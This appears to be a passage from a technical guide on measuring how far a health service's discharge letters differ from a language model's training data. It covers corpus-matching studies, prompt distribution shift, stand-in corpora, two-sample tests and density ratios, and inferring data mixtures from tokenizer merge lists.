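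Corpora differ in more than vocabulary, so the team also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words fitted seven benchmarks, kept the best 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Average accuracy on those benchmarks rose with each stricter selection. Keeping only the best 20% raised it by about four percentage points in the run that the team checked for test questions in the training data, and by 3.4 points after they removed the suspect documents. On FineWeb-Edu, the same selection raised the average from 59.1% to 61.9%. Four other benchmarks, which the team had not used to choose the documents, showed no consistent improvement, so the gain came from resemblance to particular tests and not from better documents in general.

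The team then tested the filter on a 30-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining. Continuing on the usual mix of about 2 trillion tokens raised the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 71.2% to 75.6%. A run with filtered web text reached 74.3% on a tenth as many tokens. This evidence is weaker because the team reports no run of the same length on unfiltered text, and such a run might have done nearly as well.

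Kim and colleagues found that their measure did not rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic word problems or a benchmark in languages other than English. They tested models before any instruction fine-tuning, mostly by checking which of several given answers a model assigned the highest probability. The health service's model has been fine-tuned, writes out its own lists and receives more Portuguese than English. The results make it plausible that the training mix affects that model's accuracy, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

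Effect sizes also differ greatly between studies. Choosing documents with a better overall match raised scores by a few points on average, whereas scores in the arithmetic study differed by up to 70 points between the rarest and most common numbers. An average over a whole benchmark, or over all of a hospital's letters, can hide a large loss on a few rare items.

### Prompts from other times, users and places

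Each later stage of a model's training has its own data distribution. Parker Seegmiller and Sarah Masud Preum studied the fine-tuning stage in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took the English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and divided the prompts by time, type of user and location. This gave 27 training sets, each with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts and the OpenAI models' responses. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 models.

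They then created 192 settings in which a model was tested on prompts from a different period, user group or place than its training data. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts that matched the test. Both models responded to the same 100 prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o judged which response was better or declared a tie. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average.

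That 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A losing response could still have been correct. If two models both extracted the right medicines but one set them out more clearly, the clearer one could win every comparison even though both were 100% accurate.

The average also combines very different results. Overlap in the table is the MAUVE score, which is close to 1 when two sets of prompts are alike and close to 0 when they differ. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

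| What differed | Settings | Overlap | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The published rates leave 2% to 3% of comparisons unaccounted for.)

Models trained on older prompts did only slightly worse than the oracle models, losing about 54% of the comparisons that were not ties. The gap is small partly because of how the training data was divided. For prompts from month 5, for example, the oracle was trained on months 0 to 5 and an older model on months 0 to 2, so much of their data came from the same period, and only about a sixth of the oracle's came from month 5 itself. For user groups and locations, the oracle was trained entirely on data from the matching group. The 44% and 88% figures therefore do not show that a change of place is twice as harmful as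 the passage of time.

Better training data in some groups cannot explain the large losses. Each of the nine locations and eight user groups served as the source of both a mismatched model and a test. If Californian prompts had been better training data, models trained on them would have won on tests from other locations, but mismatched models hardly ever won.

Repetition may explain part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. They removed exact duplicates, but near-copies could still have appeared in both an oracle's training set and its test. This would let the oracle beat its opponent without being better at following new instructions. A hospital's discharge letters are also highly repetitive, so a model fine-tuned on that hospital's own letters might gain as much. But the gain would measure the benefit of having seen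 the template more than the model's ability to read letters in general.

Measured distance only partly predicted the losses. As the interval between training and test grew, overlap fell and losses rose. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo, which overlapped unusually well with those from California (0.54), lost 77% of its comparisons on the California prompts, against an average of 88% for all locations. But the relationship did not hold across the three types of change. User groups had the highest overlap in the table and locations had almost none, yet their loss rates were nearly identical. A deployer that flagged any overlap below 0.5 would have detected most of the differences in location but missed many of those between user groups.

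Both models in each comparison started from the same base and so had the same pretraining. The study therefore does not test whether distance from the pretraining corpus predicts errors. It covers only the last stage of training, on small datasets and with models of at most 14 billion parameters. Commercial developers fine-tune on far more varied material, which could narrow the gap between groups.

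One of its measures, perplexity, bears indirectly on pretraining. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text. User groups differed no more in perplexity than random samples did, although the models still lost 87% of the comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had exposed the models to so much text that few prompts were hard for them to predict.

### Whether everything is in distribution for a large model

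If few prompts are improbable under a pretrained model, perhaps nothing a deployer sends it is outside its training distribution. On this view, a corpus of trillions of tokens contains nearly everything, including Portuguese in both main varieties, package leaflets, medical forums, abbreviations and badly scanned forms. The corpus would contain text similar to every ordinary letter, so distance from it could not explain much about the model's errors. The density ratio would also matter less than it seems, because a model that reached 95% accuracy in both languages would keep that accuracy if the mix of languages changed, whether the ratio for Portuguese was 6 or 200.

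On this view, a model could also do well on rare material by learning procedures and applying them to new cases. To look for signs of this, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on different documents. For mathematical problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, often by demonstrating the method in a formula or in code. If extraction works in the same way, a model could learn from English letters to find the list of discharge medicines and ignore those that the hospital stopped, then do the same with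 Portuguese letters.

AI systems have since produced answers that no corpus could have contained. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and on the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis about prime numbers. Both problems were open when the models were trained, so the systems must have combined known methods in new ways.

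Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the same. This test places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without giving it the rules. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

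These achievements rule out a simple version of the distance hypothesis, in which a model fails at anything it has not seen. They are weaker evidence that distance no longer matters for routine work. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its models were trained on similar games. The 100% score also came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The training data were identical in both runs, so the difference came entirely from how the evaluators connected the model to the test.

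The mathematical results also involved a kind of checking that the health service lacks. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. A proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts, and one success is enough. The health service needs a correct list from every letter, usually on the first attempt, and a pharmacist has to read about as much to check a list as to write one.

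Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of reliability directly. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they were consistently right across repeated attempts and all four variants in only 86% of families. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress over the preceding six months.

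These failures show that success on very hard problems does not guarantee reliability on simple ones, but they do not by themselves show that training data caused the errors. Kelly and colleagues did not compare their questions with a training corpus. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the way a model processes images could cause such errors however many similar pictures it was trained on. A question's distance from the training data is also the same on every attempt, so it could help explain how often a model fails but not why one attempt succeeds and the next does not. The researchers had selected questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts, so failures were more common than on easy questions in general.

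The experiments on public corpora are a better test of the claim that a large corpus contains everything. Kim and colleagues found that all four of their corpora contained nearly all the words in the benchmarks, yet accuracy still varied with how often the relevant words occurred. Their models were small, and a larger model may need fewer examples of each word. Even so, the fact that something is in the training data does not show that a model handles it well.

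### Which kinds of resemblance to measure

For the discharge letters, the evidence supports measuring a few specific features rather than using an overall similarity score, which would miss too much. User groups with fairly similar prompts had almost the same loss rate as locations with very different prompts.

Language comes first because it is easy to identify and retraining experiments have linked it to accuracy. Adding the test language to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy in most of Dhaliwal and colleagues' comparisons. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an older model, was about 18% less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English. But the paper also cites a finding that models pretrained in English tended to outperform models trained in Chinese on tasks in Chinese, so a language's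 share of the corpus is not a complete guide to accuracy. The service should therefore check more Portuguese letters if Portuguese makes up a low share of the corpus, but judge the model's accuracy by the pharmacists' results.

The match between the task and the fine-tuning data probably matters just as much, but it is harder to measure because developers rarely release those data. It depends on the form of the request and the output, such as whether the model was fine-tuned to extract lists from long documents, and whether it was trained to do so in Portuguese. K2-Horizon had trouble with folders other than /workspace, which shows how narrow such a mismatch can be.

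Names of medicines, unusual doses and local abbreviations are worth counting individually. A letter can resemble thousands of others and still contain one brand name that is rare in the model's training data, and a single wrong medicine makes the whole list wrong. The service could sort medicines into tenfold bands by how often they occur in a public corpus, which is precise enough if accuracy changes noticeably only when the number of mentions multiplies.

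The CLIP experiments suggest that the useful question about layout and document type is whether the training data contained that kind of document at all. Finding a large collection of clinical letters in various formats would be more informative than finding one very similar letter in a public dataset.

The service can test whichever features it chooses on letters that the pharmacists have already checked, analysing Portuguese and English letters separately. If lists with rare medicines are wrong no more often than other lists in the same language, the service can stop counting rare medicines and spend the pharmacists' time on something else.

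## Comparing deployment inputs with a stand-in corpus

The health service can count languages, document types and medicine names in its own letters, but it also needs to know how common they were in the training data. If the developer publishes no sample of that data, the usual substitute is an open dataset, called a stand-in corpus. The service chooses a corpus, draws a sample that matches the letters in everything except what it wants to study, and measures the distance between the sample and the letters. It then works out how wrong the result could be, given that the developer trained on different data.

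### Choosing the corpus

Most open corpora for pretraining consist largely of pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* is a cleaned English collection of such pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion corpus made from the roughly 60% of pages that FineWeb's English filter rejects. The Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3 to train its open Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the share of each source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that contains only text in the public domain or under an open licence.

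| Corpus | Size | Newest text | Languages | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 18.5 trillion tokens | June 2025 | English | Web pages |
| FineWeb2 | 20 terabytes | April 2024 | Over 1,000, not including English | Web pages |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining mix) | 5.9 trillion tokens | December 2024 | English | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematics |
| Common Pile v0.1 | 8 terabytes | Late 2024 | Mainly English | 30 sources, including research papers, code, books and government documents |

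FineWeb2 is the obvious choice for the Portuguese letters. A stand-in for all of pretraining would also need English, so the service would have to combine FineWeb2 with FineWeb or Dolma 3 and choose the proportions. Any density ratio for language it then calculated would only reflect the proportions it chose.

All four corpora are too old to contain a medicine launched in 2026, but the service could directly search Common Crawl's raw crawl from October 2026, which has 2.16 billion pages.

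It is hard to say how closely any of these corpora resembles a commercial model's data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) judged the Pile, which mixes web pages with academic, medical, legal and other sources, closer than the web-only C4 to what developers had reported for GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla. Developers of newer models have mostly reported too little for such a comparison. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues noted this about Llama 3 and Mixtral in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

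Developers that publish their recipes use mostly web text but differ in what else they include. Code and mathematics make up about 10% of the Olmo 3 mix and 15% of the first-stage mix for SmolLM3, another open model, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Dolma 3 is therefore a more realistic stand-in than FineWeb, which probably contains little code. But if the developer's EU summary names a public dataset, the service should start with it.

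### What open corpora leave out

No open corpus represents the data that a developer licenses privately. Anyone may reuse the "openly licensed" text in the Common Pile, but a publisher that sells its drug reference works to one developer does not normally let that developer republish them.

User data is missing for privacy reasons. WildChat is a public exception, but its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Hospitals are unlikely to have shared patients' letters on those terms.

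Some synthetic datasets are public, but they are not the developer's own. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), for example, describes 4.8 trillion tokens of text machine-translated into 36 languages from the same 155 million English documents. Another developer may have used a different generating model, instructions and source texts, each of which changes the text produced. Kandpal and colleagues left model-generated text out of the Common Pile because its legal status is unsettled.

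Reinforcement learning data resembles a corpus of documents even less, because the model produces its attempts at tasks during training. An open collection of tasks might resemble the developer's tasks, but it would not include those attempts or their scores. A comparison with web text therefore concerns only pretraining, so the service cannot use it to judge whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning covered medication extraction.

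These stand-ins for pretraining data contain few documents like discharge letters because their makers filtered them out. The Olmo 3 team removed PDFs that linked medical information to a particular person, unless the document was a type meant for publication. It also removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Hugging Face removed list-like pages from FineWeb. All of these filters could exclude a discharge letter with a medication chart. A commercial developer may have used other filters or licensed clinical records, so a lack of discharge letters in Dolma 3 is weak evidence that the service's model trained on few of them.

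### Drawing matched samples

The service should compare its discharge letters with the clinical documents in the stand-in corpus, which it can find with a topic classifier or a list of medical terms. If it used web pages in general, every measure would show an almost total difference, since recipes and football reports look nothing like discharge letters. The search has to work equally well in English and Portuguese, because a list of English terms would find mostly English documents and make Portuguese look rarer than it is.

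The letters and the corpus documents also need to be compared at the same length. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found that the average text has 477 tokens in C4 but 1,235 in DCLM, although both come from Common Crawl. The service could take a random 400-token passage from each letter and each document, because always taking the first 400 tokens would often miss the medication list.

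Where there is a choice, the sample should come from the mix the developer trained on. Code makes up 1.5% of the text the Olmo 3 team collected but 6.9% of the final mix, because the team repeated code and discarded much of the web text. Hugging Face offers random samples of FineWeb, the smallest with 10 billion tokens, so there is no need to download the whole corpus.

Letters from one hospital share whole sentences, so if the service trains a classifier on some letters and tests it on others, it should keep each hospital's letters on one side of the split. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising templates. The service should also split the stand-in sample at random and measure the distance between the halves, which shows how large a distance arises by chance.

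### Measuring the distance

Every measure works on a simplified version of the texts and misses whatever the simplification removes. N-gram coverage reduces an input to short runs of n tokens and gives the share that also occur in the corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) makes such searches fast with an index that lists every position in a corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the places of the first and last in the list give the count. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

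Liu and colleagues indexed Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, about 5 trillion tokens in all. Those corpora are mainly English, so the service would have to use the team's released software to build its own index of Portuguese text from FineWeb2. The index needs seven bytes per token, or 700 gigabytes for 100 billion tokens.

Long phrases are often missing from a corpus even when the text is ordinary. At each point in a set of human-written documents, Liu and colleagues looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the Pile. The median length was six tokens. A ten-token phrase without a match therefore doesn't indicate that a letter is unusual, and short phrases or single medicine names are more informative. A match also doesn't show that a phrase has the same meaning in both texts. On a prescription in Portugal, "SOS" means "take as needed", but most matches on the web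 would be about emergencies.

Embeddings capture more of the meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces from a text, with similar texts receiving similar numbers. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) ran two sets of tweets through six language models, one drawn from tweets with emoticons and the other from tweets about chosen subjects. When they plotted the two main directions of variation in the embeddings, the sets were visibly separate for five of the six models.

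Vargas and colleagues call their method an ad hoc, qualitative measure, not a proper test statistic. If the embeddings differ, the texts must differ too, but different texts can have nearly identical embeddings, as when two letters differ only in a dose. Some multilingual models also place translations close together, which helps with searching but would hide the change in language that the service wants to measure.

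MAUVE, the overlap score from the earlier comparison of user prompts, groups the embeddings from both samples into clusters and measures how closely the two samples agree in the share that falls into each cluster. Differences inside a cluster don't affect the score. If all Portuguese cardiology letters fell into one cluster, a change from European to Brazilian Portuguese among them would leave the score unchanged.

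In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum compared MAUVE with three other measures, using 1,000 prompts from each set. MAUVE was the best at distinguishing real changes from random variation, but measures can give different results for the same kind of change. In the runs with Llama3-8B, prompts from different periods had an average MAUVE score of 0.51, far below the 0.96 for random samples, but an average Δ-score of 0.496, where 0.5 means no shift.

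Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does without clusters. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are, and compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(letter, letter) + average k(document, document) − 2 × average k(letter, document)

If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and MMD² is about zero. For example, let k be 1 when two texts are in the same language and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60% of the letters and 10% of the stand-in documents are in Portuguese, and the rest are in English. Two random letters share a language with probability 0.52 (0.4² + 0.6²), two documents with probability 0.82, and a letter and a document with probability 0.42. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.42, or 0.50.

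To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the analyst pools the samples, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates MMD². The function k usually compares embeddings and falls smoothly as the distance between them grows. If it falls too quickly or too slowly, the test can miss a real difference.

The classifier two-sample test leaves the choice of features to a learning algorithm. The analyst trains a classifier on half of each sample to tell letters from stand-in documents, then tests it on the other half. If the samples come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy significantly above 50% means that the samples differ in some way, but the classifier may have relied on a difference that does not matter to the service.

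### How many examples the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created ten kinds of shift, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one category, and varied the share of images affected. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of shifts each detected at the 5% significance level.

| Method | 10 examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
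|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not tested |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful method used a classifier that the researchers had trained on the original data to recognise what an image showed. For each category, they compared the probabilities the classifier gave in the two samples, and they corrected for the number of comparisons. The health service cannot train such a classifier on the developer's data, but it could train one on the stand-in to recognise medical specialties, then compare its outputs on the two samples.

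The classifier two-sample test did badly with 100 examples or fewer because it must use half of the data to train a classifier to tell the samples apart before it can test for a difference. The kernel tests used at most 1,000 examples because the computation they require grows with the square of the sample size.

Partial shifts were harder to detect. With 1,000 examples, the best method detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. If a small hospital joined the service and wrote a tenth of its letters, the service could easily miss the change, so it would be better to test that hospital's letters separately.

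These rates may not hold for text, where pretrained embeddings could make a test more sensitive. A classifier can also be sensitive when it is trained on a lot of text. Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a small language model on 160 million tokens from each of two corpora, C4 and FineWeb, and the model assigned new texts to the right corpus about 87% of the time.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

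A classifier's outputs can also provide the density ratio. Suppose the service draws 1,000 of its letters and 1,000 clinical documents from the stand-in, a tenth of them in Portuguese. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the letters from the documents using only the language of each text. Let c be the probability the classifier gives that a text is one of the letters.

| Language | Stand-in documents | Letters | c | c/(1 − c) |
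|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 400 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 600 | 0.86 | 6 |

The classifier does best by labelling every Portuguese text a letter and every English text a stand-in document. It then labels 600 letters and 900 stand-in documents correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

This accuracy gives a minimum for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the shares two distributions give to the same group of inputs. For language, the difference is 60% − 10%, or 0.5. With equal samples, the best possible accuracy is (1 + distance)/2, so 75% accuracy implies a distance of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The distance between the distributions of full texts is at least 0.5, because details other than language could improve the best classifier's accuracy but could not reduce it.

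The last column follows from the definition of c. With equal samples, c = q(x)/(q(x) + p′(x)), where p′ is how common a kind of text is in the stand-in. Dividing c by 1 − c gives q(x)/p′(x), which is 6 for Portuguese. If the samples are unequal, c/(1 − c) has to be multiplied by the ratio of documents to letters. With 9,000 documents and 1,000 letters, c for Portuguese falls to 0.4 and c/(1 − c) to 0.67, and multiplying by 9,000/1,000 gives 6 again.

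The method works well for a few broad features but poorly for full texts. A classifier that receives the whole letter may output a probability close to 0 or 1 for every letter. An output of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99 and an output of 0.999 gives 999, so a tiny error in the output can change the ratio tenfold.

Even a perfect classifier compares deployment inputs with the stand-in, not with the training data. If Portuguese makes up 60% of deployment inputs and 10% of the stand-in, the classifier gives a ratio of 6. But if Portuguese made up only 3% of the relevant training data, the true ratio is 0.60/0.03, or 20. The stand-in's share of Portuguese is 3.3 times too high, so the ratio is 3.3 times too low.

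Public figures for text in general don't establish how much of the training data is Portuguese. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that 3.16% of web pages are in Portuguese, which would give a ratio of 19. If K2-Horizon's developers sampled their multilingual text evenly, Portuguese made up 0.16% of the pretraining mix (2.3% of the 7% that was multilingual), and the ratio would be about 370.

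### Detecting formatting instead of content

A classifier that receives full texts may separate the samples by differences in processing. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from C4 and FineWeb, a newly trained classifier reached 72% accuracy, down from 87% with the formatting intact. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 63%, the same as the average for two machine-learning researchers who tried the task by eye. So formatting accounted for much of the difference, but the vocabulary and content differed too.

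Some of these traces come from software. The program that extracted DCLM's text often inserted blank lines between sentences, which makes DCLM documents easy to recognise. Hugging Face replaced the email addresses in FineWeb with standard placeholders. If the health service replaces patients' names with its own placeholders, a classifier could use those alone to tell its letters from FineWeb documents with near-perfect accuracy, and that accuracy would not measure any difference in medical language.

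The service should put both samples through the same text extraction, remove placeholders and letterheads, and look at the texts the classifier is most confident about. It should then retrain the classifier on text without formatting. The original result is still worth keeping, because layout can cause extraction errors, for example when a table separates current medicines from stopped ones. If accuracy drops sharply without formatting, layout is a large part of the difference, and the service can check whether it affects the lists.

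### How far the stand-in can mislead

The triangle inequality limits the error in a distance. Let d be the total variation distance, P the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution and P′ the stand-in. Going from Q to P by way of P′ cannot be shorter than going directly, so

d(Q,P) ≤ d(Q,P′) + d(P′,P).

The same rule for the other two sides of the triangle gives d(Q,P′) ≤ d(Q,P) + d(P′,P) and d(P′,P) ≤ d(Q,P′) + d(Q,P). Rearranging both and combining them with the first line gives

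|d(Q,P′) − d(P′,P)| ≤ d(Q,P) ≤ d(Q,P′) + d(P′,P).

For language, the measured distance d(Q,P′) is 0.5. If Portuguese makes up 10% of the stand-in and 3% of the training data, d(P′,P) is 0.07, and the true distance must lie between 0.43 and 0.57. It is 0.57 (60% − 3%), the top of that range. The bound also holds for MMD if the analyst takes the square root of MMD², but not for MAUVE scores, which do not satisfy the triangle inequality.

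However, d(P′,P) depends on the undisclosed training data. If the developer publishes the language shares of that data, the health service can calculate d(P′,P), but then the service no longer needs a stand-in for language. Otherwise, it has to assume a value or try to infer the language mix from the model's behaviour.

Distances between open corpora suggest how large d(P′,P) might be, and for full texts they are large. An accuracy of 87% in telling C4 from FineWeb implies a total variation distance of about 0.75 or more, although both are filtered English text from Common Crawl. If the developer's corpus is 0.75 from the stand-in and the letters are close to 1 from it, the true distance between the letters and the developer's corpus could be anything from about 0.25 to 1. The bound is useful only for a few broad features, such as language, on which the service has reason to think the two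 corpora are close.

A small error in the distance can also accompany a large error in the density ratio. If the service knew only that d(P′,P) for language was at most 0.07, the Portuguese share of training could be anywhere from 3% to 17%, and the ratio anywhere from 20 down to 3.5. If d(P′,P) could be as large as 0.10, the share could be zero and the ratio would have no upper limit. Comparing the corpora directly would barely reveal the problem, because a classifier using only language could tell a corpus with 10% Portuguese from one with 3% just 53.5% of the time. Mansour and Heckel also warn that classifiers confuse datasets that draw on the same sources in different proportions.

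Despite this uncertainty, the service can be confident that Portuguese is more common in the letters than in the training data. This would be false only if Portuguese made up at least 60% of the training data, which would put d(P′,P) at 0.5 or more. That is very unlikely for a general-purpose model. The service cannot tell whether the ratio is 6 or 20, but being confident that it is above 1 is enough to justify checking more Portuguese letters.

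### Significant but harmless differences

A significant result from a two-sample test means that the distributions probably differ, however slightly. With 10,000 test texts, a classifier needs only about 50.8% accuracy to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level, which corresponds to a total variation distance of less than 0.02. A significant result is even less informative with a stand-in corpus, because nobody expects hospital letters and web documents to have the same distribution. The size of the difference and the features that account for it are more informative.

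Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts that were easy to detect. They trained an image classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their method detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a highly significant difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had long treated the split as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, and this difference was also harmless.

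They suggest having people label the examples that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, then checking the model's accuracy on those. The health service would rank the letters by c and give the highest-ranked ones to the pharmacists to label. It should do this separately for each language. Otherwise, it will only rediscover that the model does worse in Portuguese.

Suppose the model correctly extracts 70% of the lists in 200 random Portuguese letters but only 55% of those in the 200 letters least like the stand-in corpus. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The pharmacists can then look for what the less similar letters have in common. If both figures are close to 70%, whatever makes those letters unusual probably has little effect on extraction, however statistically significant the test result was.

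## Inferring the training data from the model

A stand-in corpus cannot show how much Portuguese a developer used, but the model and the software released with it may contain traces of the training data. The health service needs to know the overall mix of that data to estimate a density ratio. It also needs to know whether a given text or dataset was included. For example, the developer may report 94% accuracy on a public collection of clinical letters, but the service can rely on that score only if those letters were not in the training data.

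### Mixture weights from a tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most developers build one with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes (roughly, single characters), counts every neighbouring pair in a body of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, recounting after each merge. The resulting tokenizer includes an ordered list of the merges, and Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* how to use that order to infer the mix of text the tokenizer was built from. The method can work even for closed models, because their developers often publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate the cost of a query.

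Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from an unknown mix of English and Portuguese, and its first four merges were "th", "de", "in" and "os". An analyst counts those pairs in a sample of each language. The counts here are invented.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs in English | Per 1,000 pairs in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| de | 10 | 20 |
| in | 15 | 5 |
| os | 5 | 20 |

Let s be the Portuguese share of the mix. The algorithm merged "th" before "de", so "th" must have been at least as common:

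30(1 − s) ≥ 10(1 − s) + 20s, which gives s ≤ 50%.

It merged "de" before "in":

10(1 − s) + 20s ≥ 15(1 − s) + 5s, which gives s ≥ 25%.

And it merged "in" before "os":

15(1 − s) + 5s ≥ 5(1 − s) + 20s, which gives s ≤ 40%.

Four merges place the Portuguese share between 25% and 40%. Every later merge narrows the range, since the chosen pair must have been at least as common as any other at that step. The analyst has to recount the pairs after each merge because a merge changes how often other pairs occur. For example, joining "t" and "h" removes many instances of the pair "he".

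With more languages, each share becomes an unknown, and every merge still gives linear inequalities, in which the shares are multiplied by counts and added. Linear programming, a standard technique, can solve such a system. The analyst's samples are not the developer's own text, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that minimize their total.

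They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known random mixtures, 100 for each setting. With ten languages, the typical error in a language's estimated share was about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mainly English text, such as books and Wikipedia, which have most of their vocabulary in common, it was about 1.3 points. In both cases the samples came from the same corpora as the tokenizers' training text, an advantage an outsider would not have. When they trained tokenizers on web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points. So a distribution shift between the analyst's samples and the hidden data makes this method less accurate too.

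The estimated mix of training data varies widely between commercial tokenizers. Text in languages other than English made up 3.2% of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer, 39% for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo. Code made up 63% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for the first two generations of Claude. Anthropic did not publish the tokenizer for Claude 3, so the method can't be applied to it.

The estimate for Portuguese in GPT-4o was 2.3%. If the model's training mix was the same, the health service's density ratio would be 0.60/0.023, or about 26. An error of one percentage point either way in the estimate would put the ratio between 18 and 46. That range is still much narrower than the one left by the EU's public summary, which was anything above 0.6.

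The method needs the ordered merge list, which developers could stop publishing. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without the list, and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. The estimates are also coarse. As *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) points out, they give shares for whole languages, subjects or sources, so they would not show how often a particular brand of medicine appeared.

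### When the tokenizer's data differ from the model's

A tokenizer's merges depend only on the text its developer built it from, and that text may have a different mix from the model's training data. For GPT-3, for example, OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's data were 99.1% English. An analyst who took this as GPT-3's own mix would put the density ratio for Portuguese at 67 or more, whereas the language shares OpenAI published give a minimum of 8.6.

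Developers commonly reuse tokenizers this way. OpenAI also used GPT-3.5's tokenizer for GPT-4, and Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's. The service should therefore find out which model first used a given tokenizer.

Even a tokenizer made for a particular model can be trained on a different mix of data from the model itself. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first LLaMA, but they made up an estimated 23.1% of its tokenizer's training data. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because their vocabulary is more standard. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's own pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. Both accounts could be right if Meta used the same sources for the tokenizer and the model but in different proportions.

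Developers also have little need to train the tokenizer on the whole corpus. In *How Much is Enough?* (2025), a tokenizer trained on 150 to 180 gigabytes of text had over 90% of the vocabulary of one trained on 900 gigabytes. A random sample would preserve the language shares, but a developer might oversample smaller languages so that the tokenizer handles them efficiently. The estimate for Portuguese would then be too high.

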